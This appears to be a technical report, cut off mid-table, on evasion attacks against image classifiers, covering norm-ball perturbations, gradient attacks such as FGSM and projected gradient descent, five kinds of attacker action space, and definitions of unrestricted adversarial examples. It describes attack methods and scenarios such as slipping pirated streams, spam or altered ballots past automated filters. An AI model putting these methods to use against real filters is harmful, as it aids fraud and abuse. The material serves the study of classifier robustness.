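# Content-preserving and content-constrained attacks on image classifiers

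## Evasion attacks and the inputs an attacker may use

In content-preserving and content-constrained attacks, an attacker tries to make an image classifier err on a picture that still shows what the attacker needs it to show. Someone who uploads a banned photograph wants viewers to recognise the person in it, and a spammer wants readers to see the advertisement. Neither has much reason to keep the alteration small. Yet most research on fooling classifiers assumes that the attacker takes a given image and makes a barely noticeable change to it. This assumption comes from the practicalities of scoring attacks.

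### Classifiers and evasion

An image classifier is a function that assigns each image one label from a fixed set. Its input is a list of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour image. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, including cat, ship and truck. A modern classifier is usually a neural network that computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Its designers train it on labelled images, adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls.

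NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks that corrupt the data or the model itself during training, and "evasion" for attacks that leave a trained classifier unchanged and feed it a misleading input. This report covers evasion. Evasion attacks existed before they became associated with neural networks, and NIST dates the first demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used gradients to find evasive inputs for several common types of classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also from 2013, did something similar to deep image classifiers and gave such inputs their usual name, adversarial examples.

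Attackers can evade a classifier without using any mathematics. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing detector that works partly from images of web pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures, apparently without optimising the changes.

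An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. For example, someone uploading a banned photograph doesn't care whether the filter labels it a holiday snap or a landscape. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, as when somebody tries to pass a face-recognition gate as a specific employee. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first decade, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks. Untargeted attacks are easier because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this as a sanity check in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*: if a defence appears to hold up better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, somebody probably ran the untargeted attack badly.

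Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Some systems return confidence scores, which a black-box attacker can use to estimate how to change the image. Others return only the final label, so the attacker has to search for the boundary between two labels by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute classifier and attack that with full knowledge, and the resulting image often fools the real target too. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers because they want the worst case, though few real attackers know that much.

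### One notation

A classifier $f$ returns a label $f(x)$ for an image $x$. Whether that label is a mistake depends on what the image shows. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) represents this with an oracle $o$, where $o(x)$ is the label that human judgement assigns to $x$. *When Not to Classify* (2017) similarly describes evasion as a change after which the classifier disagrees with "a consensus human decision".

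The human oracle is an idealisation, since real people disagree and make mistakes when hurried. It also does not cover every image, because Song and colleagues define $o$ only on images that look realistic to people. Television static, for example, has no correct label among cat, ship and truck.

The last symbol is $A$, the action space, meaning the set of inputs the attacker is allowed to submit. An attack is then a search for an image $x'$ such that

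$$x' \in A \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq o(x').$$

For a targeted attack with desired label $t$, the second condition becomes $f(x') = t$ while $o(x') \neq t$.

This definition does not mention an original image or a small change. If the attacker has a starting point, it enters only through $A$. An untouched photograph therefore counts as a successful attack whenever $A$ contains it and the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It takes no effort and succeeds 6% of the time against a classifier that errs on 6% of ordinary photographs.

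So attackers differ mainly in their action space $A$. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of action space, according to what the input must look like or contain. The action space that researchers have studied most does not exactly fit any of the five.

### The norm-ball attack

In the standard setting the attacker receives an image $x$ with known label $y$, drawn from the same source as the test data, and may add a perturbation $\delta$, a list of changes to the pixel values. A norm measures the size of $\delta$, and a budget $\epsilon$ caps it:

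$$A(x) = \{\, x + \delta \;:\; \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

This set is the norm ball around $x$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, sets the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Its $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, is 4/255.

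The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls used for CIFAR-10 contain different images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing every one by the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball. Changing a single value by 0.5 keeps the image inside the $\ell_2$ ball, but that change is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

How does an attacker find a bad image in the ball? *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the problem as finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Later work mostly turned this round, fixing the budget and looking for the most damaging perturbation within it:

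$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $L$ is the training loss. The attacker really wants a wrong label, but the label jumps from one value to another and gives no hint of direction on the way. The loss changes smoothly, so its gradient shows how to alter each pixel to make the network less confident in $y$.

The cheapest method takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and move every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

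$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works using a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the one-step method gave a CIFAR-10 network an error rate of 87.15%.

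Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version standard. Projected gradient descent takes a small step of size $\alpha$, pulls the result back into the ball if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{A(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

with $\Pi_{A(x)}$ standing for the pull back to the nearest permitted image. For several test images Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points in the ball. The runs ended at different images but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That is weaker than a proof that nothing worse lurks in the ball, and they acknowledged as much.

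The score for a classifier is its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \,\big].$$

$n$ is the number of test images, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Some papers report the complement, the share of images on which an attack succeeds. Because $\delta = 0$ is always permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

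Nobody can compute $R(f)$ exactly for a network of realistic size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that survive, which gives only an upper bound because a better attack might have broken more of them. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three re-evaluation papers had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied to the images on which the earlier ones failed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that scored 93.68% on the unaltered images.

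### Why the label carries over

The definition of an attack contains $o(x')$, a human judgement about an image that did not exist until the attack produced it. Yet none of the procedures above involves a person looking at anything. They work because of an assumption about the ball:

$$o(x+\delta) = o(x) = y \quad\text{for all } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

If the change is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, and its label $y$ in the dataset remains correct. The condition $f(x') \neq o(x')$ then reduces to $f(x') \neq y$, which a program can check by looking up $y$. Goodfellow and colleagues describe replacing a human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points", which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation.

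Carrying the original image's label over to the attacked image saves a lot of checking in evaluation and even more in defence. Adversarial training, the leading defence, attacks the classifier's own training images and teaches it the correct labels for the results. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 500 million images this way. Without label carry-over, people would have had to check hundreds of millions of attacked images, then check new ones as the network and the attacks on it changed. That much checking would probably have made the method impractical.

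Goodfellow and colleagues defended the assumption that small changes preserve an image's true label by pointing to how images are stored. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value, which discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that precision. The argument is sound but covers only very small changes, since the usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight times larger. At that size, the only support for the assumption is people's experience of looking at such images. Croce and colleagues say they take their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label *should* stay the same.

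The label copied from the original image usually still fits the attacked one, but Bartoldson and colleagues found a noticeable number of exceptions. They took the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that their best classifier got wrong, and asked three members of their own team and GPT-4 to label them. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some no longer showed any clear object, and 39% of the invalid images led the classifier and most of the human judges to the same wrong label. The researchers estimated average human accuracy on the whole attacked set at about 90%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images without error. Three people are a small sample, and the attacks were made against a highly robust network, which tends to produce attack images that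 mislead people more than those made against an ordinary one. Still, dropping the invalid images raised the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, a bigger gain than the three points by which it had beaten the previous record. The copied label is therefore a good approximation at these budgets, but it gets worse as $\epsilon$ grows.

The norm ball was convenient because a computer can check both parts of the definition, subtracting $x$ from $x'$ to see whether $x'$ is in $A$ and taking $o(x')$ from the dataset. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, recall that the researchers who introduced it meant it as a toy problem with easy evaluation and hoped that solutions would generalise. But it contains only a tiny fraction of possible images, and excludes the cropped and blurred phishing pages and a spam picture drawn from scratch.

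For those images, neither half is automatic. A heavily altered photograph has a labelled original, but the alteration may have removed the content that justified the label. An image made from nothing has no original whose label can be copied. And when $A$ consists of pictures that still show a certain person, or that carry a readable advertisement, even deciding whether $x'$ belongs to $A$ takes a judgement about content. If the attacker may change the image visibly or make it from nothing, what can replace the automatic label?

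## Five kinds of action space and what separates them

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of action space, which differ in what the attacker's picture has to keep. For example, a pirated film must still be that film, whereas a spam image only has to advertise something. The possible replacements for the automatic label depend on this requirement. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers by Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), later adopted all five kinds.

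### The five sets

Two questions separate the categories: who supplies the starting point, and what must a person still see in the finished image?

| Action space | Starting point | What a person must still see |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given image | no difference at all from that image |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given image | the same particular person, object or scene |
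| Non-suspicious input | the attacker's choice, or none | something that passes for a real, ordinary input |
| Content-constrained input | the attacker's choice, or none | the required kind of content, such as an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | the attacker's choice, or none | nothing in particular |

To write these as sets, let $X$ be all the images that the classifier accepts, and let $x$ be a starting point that the attacker did not choose. $K(x)$ is the particular content of $x$ that has to survive, such as the identity of the person in it. $P$ is the payload, the content that an input must deliver for the attacker to gain anything. Then:

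$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{ind}}(x) &= \{x' \in X : \text{no person can tell } x' \text{ from } x\} \\
A_{\text{pres}}(x) &= \{x' \in X : x' \text{ still shows } K(x)\} \\
A_{\text{non}} &= \{x' \in X : \text{a person would take } x' \text{ for an ordinary input}\} \\
A_{\text{con}}(P) &= \{x' \in X : x' \text{ carries } P\} \\
A_{\text{unc}} &= X
\end{aligned}
$$

Only $A_{\text{ind}}$ and $A_{\text{pres}}$ depend on $x$. A spammer may start from an existing picture to save work, but nobody will compare the result with that picture, so it doesn't limit what the spammer can send. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call an adversarial example "grounded" if its maker built it from a harmless sample. Being grounded describes how an image was made and doesn't determine the action space, which is the set of images the attacker could have submitted.

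The payload can be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues classify malware as content-constrained because a malicious program must still work after its author disguises it, regardless of how a person would interpret the code.

Their example of an unconstrained attacker is a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. The thief can hold anything up to the camera. Song and colleagues defined the human oracle only on realistic images, so the notation from the previous section needs an extra label, such as "not the owner", before an abstract pattern that opens the phone can count as a mistake.

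### Which sets contain which

Three of the sets fit inside one another, and all of them fit inside $X$:

$$A_{\text{ind}}(x) \subseteq A_{\text{pres}}(x) \subseteq A_{\text{con}}(P) \subseteq X, \quad\text{provided } K(x) \text{ includes } P.$$

If nobody can tell $x'$ from $x$, then $x'$ shows whatever $x$ shows. Gilmer and colleagues call such changes "axiomatically content-preserving". Each changed image has to be compared with the original, because a long enough chain of undetectable steps could turn one face into another.

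The proviso matters for the step from $A_{\text{pres}}(x)$ to $A_{\text{con}}(P)$. If the content to be preserved is the text of an advertisement, every image that preserves it also advertises. But a spammer who starts from a holiday photograph could preserve its content perfectly without advertising anything.

The norm ball has no fixed place in this chain. Gilmer and colleagues regard it as closest in spirit to the indistinguishable set, and a very small ball lies inside that set but excludes much of it. For example, moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most photographs it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Enlarging the ball to include such images also admits obviously damaged ones, since two images at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original can differ greatly in quality. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the ball even extends beyond the content-preserving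 set, judging by the 727 attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues discarded as invalid.

The set of non-suspicious inputs, $A_{\text{non}}$, does not fit into this order. A garish advertisement carries its payload but looks odd, so it belongs to $A_{\text{con}}(P)$ and not to $A_{\text{non}}$. An ordinary street photograph that advertises nothing belongs to $A_{\text{non}}$ and not to $A_{\text{con}}(P)$. A tasteful product shot is in both sets, and television static is in neither. Content-preserving images can also look odd. For example, a film with a thick purple border added is still the same film. Only the indistinguishable set is contained in $A_{\text{non}}$, and only if the starting point was an ordinary input.

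Work outside image classification supports keeping these apart. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out constraints for attacks that must exist as real objects, such as PDF malware. It treats preserved meaning, which automated tests can verify, and plausibility to a human analyst as separate constraints. An attacker may face either one without the other.

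### An error near one image, or an error anywhere

The most consequential difference between a content-preserving attacker and a content-constrained one lies in where the error has to be. With a given image $x$, the content-preserving attacker succeeds if

$$\exists\, x' \in A_{\text{pres}}(x) : f(x') \neq o(x').$$

The content-constrained attacker succeeds if

$$\exists\, x' \in A_{\text{con}}(P) : f(x') \neq o(x').$$

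The sets are related in a simple way. Take every image that carries the payload, and collect all the images that preserve its content. As long as the preserved content always includes the payload, the result is the whole content-constrained set:

$$A_{\text{con}}(P) = \bigcup_{x \in A_{\text{con}}(P)} A_{\text{pres}}(x).$$

Every image preserves its own content, so a content-constrained attacker is a content-preserving attacker who can also choose the starting image $x$. This attacker needs to find only some $x$ with an error near it, which is far easier than finding an error near a given $x$.

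The change is just as large for the defender. Robust accuracy is an average over starting points, which is a sensible measure when the attacker can't choose among them. Against Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier, the attack succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. An attacker who must use a randomly drawn image therefore has about a one in four chance of success, while one who can use any image can pick one of the 2,629. To stop the second attacker, the classifier has to be right on every permitted input. Even a robust accuracy of 99% would leave a hundred images in that test set on which the attack works.

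Spam researchers had drawn the distinction years earlier. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) describe a "shifty spammer" who disguises messages to get them past a filter. They call the attack targeted if the spammer has a particular message to deliver, and indiscriminate if the spammer has no preference and can alter several campaigns to see which gets through. Their "targeted" refers to the choice of input, not to the desired wrong label as it does elsewhere in this report. They add that disguising a message can make it less effective, since a garbled sales pitch sells less. A spammer with only one message may have to garble it badly, while one with many can look for a message that needs little change.

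#### How many tries it takes

Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of valid inputs, meaning inputs that carry the payload, and that the attacker's tries are independent. The chance of at least one error in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n.$$

For $n = 300$ this comes to $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$, so the attacker has a 95% chance of success within 300 tries. The average number needed is 100. The attacker doesn't have to know anything about the classifier or compute gradients.

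Making the classifier more accurate gives only limited protection. For small error rates, the number of tries an attacker needs for a 95% chance of success is about 3 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% only raises that number from about 300 to about 3,000. To hold an attacker with 300 tries to a 5% chance of success, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 6,000.

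Assuming independence can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker sends 300 slight variants of a single picture, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of success is lower than 95%. But the 1% error rate applies to typical inputs, and an attacker can instead send unusual angles, cluttered backgrounds and odd lettering, which will usually have a higher error rate.

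The test set attack from the previous section is a single such try. Gilmer and colleagues also consider an attacker who keeps submitting test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which is the attacker assumed in the arithmetic above. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier was wrong on 6.32% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so 46 independent draws would give a 95% chance of at least one mistake.

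People do attack systems this way. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a joke app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These users didn't need access to the model, and presumably few had any training in machine learning.

*A Research Agenda* (2019) is about attackers who find a single mistake and exploit it repeatedly. In the example above, the classifier has a nominal error rate of 1%, but an attacker who spends about 100 tries finding an error and then submits that image another 9,900 times gets a wrong answer on 99% of submissions. The essay concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and calls for models that keep changing their decisions during use.

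*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with the stricter requirement. Attackers may submit any image, from any source, that unambiguously shows a bird or a bicycle, and the defence fails if the model makes a single confident mistake. The model may decline to answer when unsure, but on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary pictures. Brown and colleagues call their attackers "unconstrained", but in the terms used here they are content-constrained, because a picture of static or of a half-visible bird doesn't count.

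#### What query limits change

All of this assumes that the attacker can keep trying. With only ten tries, the attacker facing a 1% error rate has a 9.6% chance of finding a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban somebody after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture, which would cut the chance to 1% per account. Many attempts also attract attention. Barreno and colleagues warn that the indiscriminate spammer may look anomalous because of the volume of test messages, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of black-box attacks, says that attackers need to minimize queries to avoid alerting the provider.

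Limits of this kind mostly increase the resources an attack needs and change little about how it works. An attacker with 300 accounts is back at 95%. A limit also does little against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier and can run the search on it. Brown and colleagues allow only ten submissions a day, because people have to judge each picture, but they also give every attacker the full model, so an attacker could test a million candidates privately and submit the one that works.

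Query limits protect a system best when the model is secret and new accounts are expensive. They also hinder a content-constrained attacker who works by trial and error more than one would expect from the raw error rate, which is a reason to count them as part of the defence.

### Who looks at the picture

A person's judgement appears in four of the five definitions, but the person isn't always somebody the attacker wants to deceive.

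Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match may try to get it past an automatic copyright filter. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a content-preserving attack, because the attacker must start from that match and keep it enjoyable to watch. The viewers are on the attacker's side, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding the alterations from them. They will put up with cropping, a large added background or footage filmed off a television screen, all of which pirates use.

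An attacker posting a harassing image wants to put a compromising picture on social media, and people who come across it must recognise the victim. These viewers are neutral, in that they haven't agreed to tolerate a poor picture but aren't looking for signs of tampering either. Gilmer and colleagues again call this content-preserving, which is right if there is one specific picture. An attacker who has several can choose among them. If an attack works on a quarter of such photographs, independently of one another, an attacker with ten has a 94% chance that at least one gets through. If any picture of the victim would do, including one made from nothing, the attack is content-constrained, with the victim's identity as the payload. The difference between the two categories is therefore one of degree and depends on how many starting points the attacker has.

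In another of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, cameras compare everyone entering an area with a list of banned people, while guards who don't know the banned people's faces watch for anything strange. A group of people on the list wants to get any one of its members inside. Each can wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face, so the action space is the non-suspicious set. The undisguised face doesn't count as a starting point, because neither the cameras nor the guards ever see it. Without the guards, the same people facing the same cameras become unconstrained attackers and can wear anything. What they can physically build or wear still limits them, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate matter that could apply to any of the five categories.

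Fenaux and Kerschbaum try to put all five situations into one mathematical form, borrowed from cryptography. They imagine a "distinguisher" $D$ with human-like abilities, which looks at an image and outputs 1 if it judges the image adversarial and 0 if it judges it harmless. An attack is perfectly indistinguishable, in their general sense, if

$$\big|\Pr[D(x')=1] - \Pr[D(x)=1]\big| = 0,$$

where $x'$ comes from the adversarial images and $x$ from the harmless ones. They accept that this is too strict for practice and define a looser notion, "stealth", which allows a small gap. The formula describes the guard very well. It is a poor description of the boxing audience, who know perfectly well that they are watching a pirated stream and don't mind. For them, the question is whether the fight is still watchable, and a test for suspicious images doesn't answer it.

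The defaced stop sign is the hardest case to place. Researchers have often motivated work on small perturbations with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it and crash. An attacker who targets a particular junction starts from the sign already there. The limits on changing it depend on what people must still see. If human drivers must still stop, the alteration must preserve content. If it must also escape the notice of a road crew, it must be non-suspicious. An attacker who only wants a crash needs neither, and can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over.

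Knocking down a stop sign may make a self-driving car crash, but the framework does not define it as an attack. The classifier reports no stop sign at the junction, and a person looking at the same image would agree, so $f(x') = o(x')$. Gilmer and colleagues take this easier route, which needs no labelling error, as a warning that the game of adversarial examples may be missing something important about a system's security. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also knocks them down.

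### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had looked for a real product or service whose attackers must make indistinguishable changes and had found no compelling example. Subtlety can still help an attacker, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can usually make a visible one or start from another image.

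They tested this against examples from the literature. One proposal was to alter a number plate invisibly so that traffic cameras misread it. People may review the photographs and correct the error, so a driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate or with fake mud, which also work against human reviewers. Another was to alter a cheque invisibly so that a bank's machine reads a larger sum. A teller who compared the cheque with the transaction would immediately see the mismatch and reverse it, so ordinary forgery might serve the fraudster better.

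Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. His co-authors hold that a classifier that errs on a larger share of the permitted inputs should be easier to attack, so a defence that increases ordinary test error makes a system less secure. Goodfellow replies that this share is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends on whether errors are easy to find, can be repeated and carry over from one model to another. The one-step gradient method from the previous section produces a single candidate for each image, a tiny part of the space, yet most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it.

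On this view, a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat can be worth having if attackers are present often enough. Goodfellow cites a comparison he made with Kannan and Kurakin, in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. In a footnote, he also defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may reveal something about neural networks in general and only later bear on security.

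Goodfellow is right that the ease of finding an error matters more than the volume of errors. The test set attack is dangerous because an attacker needs only one rare mistake that they can find and reuse. But his argument is about measuring security when an attacker is present. It doesn't identify an attacker who has to keep the change invisible, and the case for basic research doesn't depend on one.

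Later researchers have proposed settings where the standard model fits. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance and, in reply to Gilmer and colleagues, called this a "perfect example" of such a setting. An advertising network has to deliver its clients' advertisements, so it can't keep drawing new ones until one evades the blocker. The blocker runs on the user's own computer, so the network can download it and study it in full. Any changes the network makes to the advertisements should also go unnoticed by the user.

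The argument about the starting point is convincing. The network wants as many of its given advertisements as possible to get through, so an average over given images is the right way to score the blocker. The argument for invisibility is weaker. Users never see the unaltered advertisement, so they can't compare the two, and a change that looks like part of the design would pass. Tramèr and colleagues do attribute to publishers and networks a motive not to spoil the browsing experience, but this discourages visible noise without ruling it out. Their network is better described as a content-preserving attacker with a strong preference for subtlety.

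Much the same applies to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), in which an attacker alters harmless images so that a safety filter wrongly blocks them, and relies on users to share the images without noticing.

Election ballots come closer to a real requirement. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker who has taken control of a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a classifier reads it as filled. If the voter skips that race, the candidate gains a vote. If the voter fills in the opponent's bubble, the ballot appears to have two marks, and officials discard it under the rule Kamal and colleagues assume.

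Officials have already fixed the ballot layout, so the attacker can't choose it. The voter knows what an empty bubble looks like and can compare it with others on the same page. Any visible mark might lead the voter to report the ballot or ask for another, so an undetectable change is much closer to a necessity here than for an advertisement.

The ballot attacker also needs more than one error. In the model that Kamal and colleagues derive, let $p_b$ be the leading candidate's share of the voters, $\Delta$ the lead over the attacker's candidate and $p_c$ the fraction of ballots with noise on them. The expected lead after the attack is

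$$\Delta - p_c\,(1 + \Delta - p_b).$$

If the leader has 50% of the vote, the rival has 48% and 2% of voters skip the race, the lead disappears once about 3.8% of ballots carry noise that works. In an election with a million voters, the attacker would need about 38,000 successful attacks on ballots whose design they didn't choose. A low average success rate would hinder this attacker, but not a spammer who can choose any picture.

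Gilmer and colleagues asked for a real system, but Kamal and colleagues state that they did not target any model in use in US elections. They trained their own classifiers on images of bubbles from a university voting centre, to study a technology that researchers have proposed as a replacement for optical scanners. The objection to the doctored cheque also partly applies, because the paper ballots survive and officials who recounted them by hand would see that the bubbles were empty.

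## What counts as the same content

A pirate can film a boxing match off a television and a spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch, but the pirate's picture must still show the match and the spammer's must carry the advertisement's message. Anyone who scores these attacks must decide whether the finished picture does so. The definitions of the action spaces didn't specify when a picture "still shows $K(x)$" or "carries $P$". Several criteria are reasonable, and they admit very different pictures.

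### Comparing two images or describing one

Whether an attack preserves content depends on both the starting image and the final one. For example, a judge must know who is in the starting image to tell whether the final image shows the same person. A content constraint applies only to the final image, so a judge can check whether it contains an advertisement without looking at any other picture.

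Each form can sometimes stand in for the other. Once a judge knows that the starting point shows a woman called Ana, the relation becomes the property "shows Ana". A moderator who has never met Ana can't take this shortcut and has to put the two pictures side by side. In the other direction, any way of describing single images yields a relation. If $g(x)$ is the description of image $x$, two images have the same content, as far as $g$ goes, when

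$$g(x) = g(x').$$

When two pictures count as matching because they have the same description, the relation is transitive, meaning that if one picture matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. Judgements that two pictures look alike are not based on such a description and need not be transitive.

### Photograph, person, category, message

A picture's content can be described in more or less detail. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate content preservation with a picture of a person that "must clearly still be that person", and the content constraint with a picture of a cat, which may be any cat. Suppose an attacker starts with a photograph of Ana holding up a card that reads "Half-price trainers on Friday". Here are five pictures the attacker might submit instead, judged at four levels of detail.

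| Submitted picture | Same photograph | Same person | Same category (a person) | Same message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph with a strong purple tint | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The photograph with the card blurred out | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Another photograph of Ana, without the card | no | yes | yes | no |
| A stranger holding the same card | no | no | yes | yes |
| The offer in plain lettering on a white background | no | no | no | yes |

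As long as Ana stays recognisable, the first three grains nest, because every version of this photograph shows Ana and every picture of Ana shows a person. Each coarser grain therefore gives the attacker more pictures to choose from. The message does not fit into this nesting. Blurring the card would remove a spammer's advertisement but would not matter to someone reposting a stolen photograph.

Labels in research datasets are nearly always categories, so most experiments test the third grain, whatever attacker the researchers have in mind. Gilmer and colleagues wanted to model a harasser who posts a compromising picture of a particular person. In their version for a dataset of handwritten digits, the image only had to clearly show the original digit. That rule would accept a 7 in somebody else's handwriting, whereas the harasser needs a picture of the same person.

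Keeping the content also doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same. If an attacker paints clothes onto a nude photograph of Ana, the picture still shows Ana, but a nudity filter would now be correct to let it through. The attack succeeds only if the picture still shows Ana and a person would still call it a nude.

### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

Researchers use the term "unrestricted adversarial example" for a misclassified image that need not lie in a norm ball, but they have disagreed from the beginning about what other conditions the image must meet. Song and colleagues called their images "generative adversarial examples" in early drafts, then switched to "unrestricted adversarial examples", which Brown and colleagues were using at the same time for a different set of images.

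Song and colleagues define the set as

$$\{\, x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; f(x) \neq o(x) \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ contains all images that look realistic to people. No original appears in the definition, which suits their attack, since it generates pictures from nothing. Their definition of a norm-ball example is stricter than the usual one. It requires a nearby test image that the classifier gets right, and it also requires the two images to have the same true label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise makes an unchanged true label part of what "adversarial perturbation" means. Under either definition, an attacked image that no longer shows its labelled object isn't an adversarial example at all. A benchmark that checks only the distance still counts it as a successful attack.

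Brown and colleagues require that people agree on what a picture shows, rather than that it look realistic. At least three judges say whether the picture contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. Answering "definitely yes" means in part that the judge is confident no other judge would guess "no". Every judge must say that the picture definitely contains one of the two and definitely doesn't contain the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. It can't be a toy or a drawing, but a photorealistic rendering is allowed.

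The most recent of the three definitions comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on people. It starts from an original $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. Let $h(x)$ be the label that people most often give image $x$, and $r(x)$ their average rating of how modified it looks. An altered image $x'$ then has to meet three conditions:

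$$h(x') = h(x), \qquad f(x') \neq h(x'), \qquad |r(x') - r(x)| \le \Delta.$$

The first requires the most common human label to stay the same, and the second requires the classifier to give some other label. In the third, $\Delta$ is a tolerance, which Fazlija and colleagues set to 0.2 in their experiment.

The third condition is called "imperceptibility", but people rate each image without seeing the original. In this report's terms, the condition requires a non-suspicious input rather than an indistinguishable perturbation. The standard also depends on where the originals come from. ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, so an altered image with the same flaws passes.

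To see how far the definitions differ, suppose a classifier confidently labels each of the following pictures "bicycle", even though a complete bird fills most of the frame.

| Picture | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untouched photograph | counts | counts | doesn't count: the classifier was wrong from the start |
| A photorealistic bird generated from nothing | counts | counts | doesn't count: there is no original |
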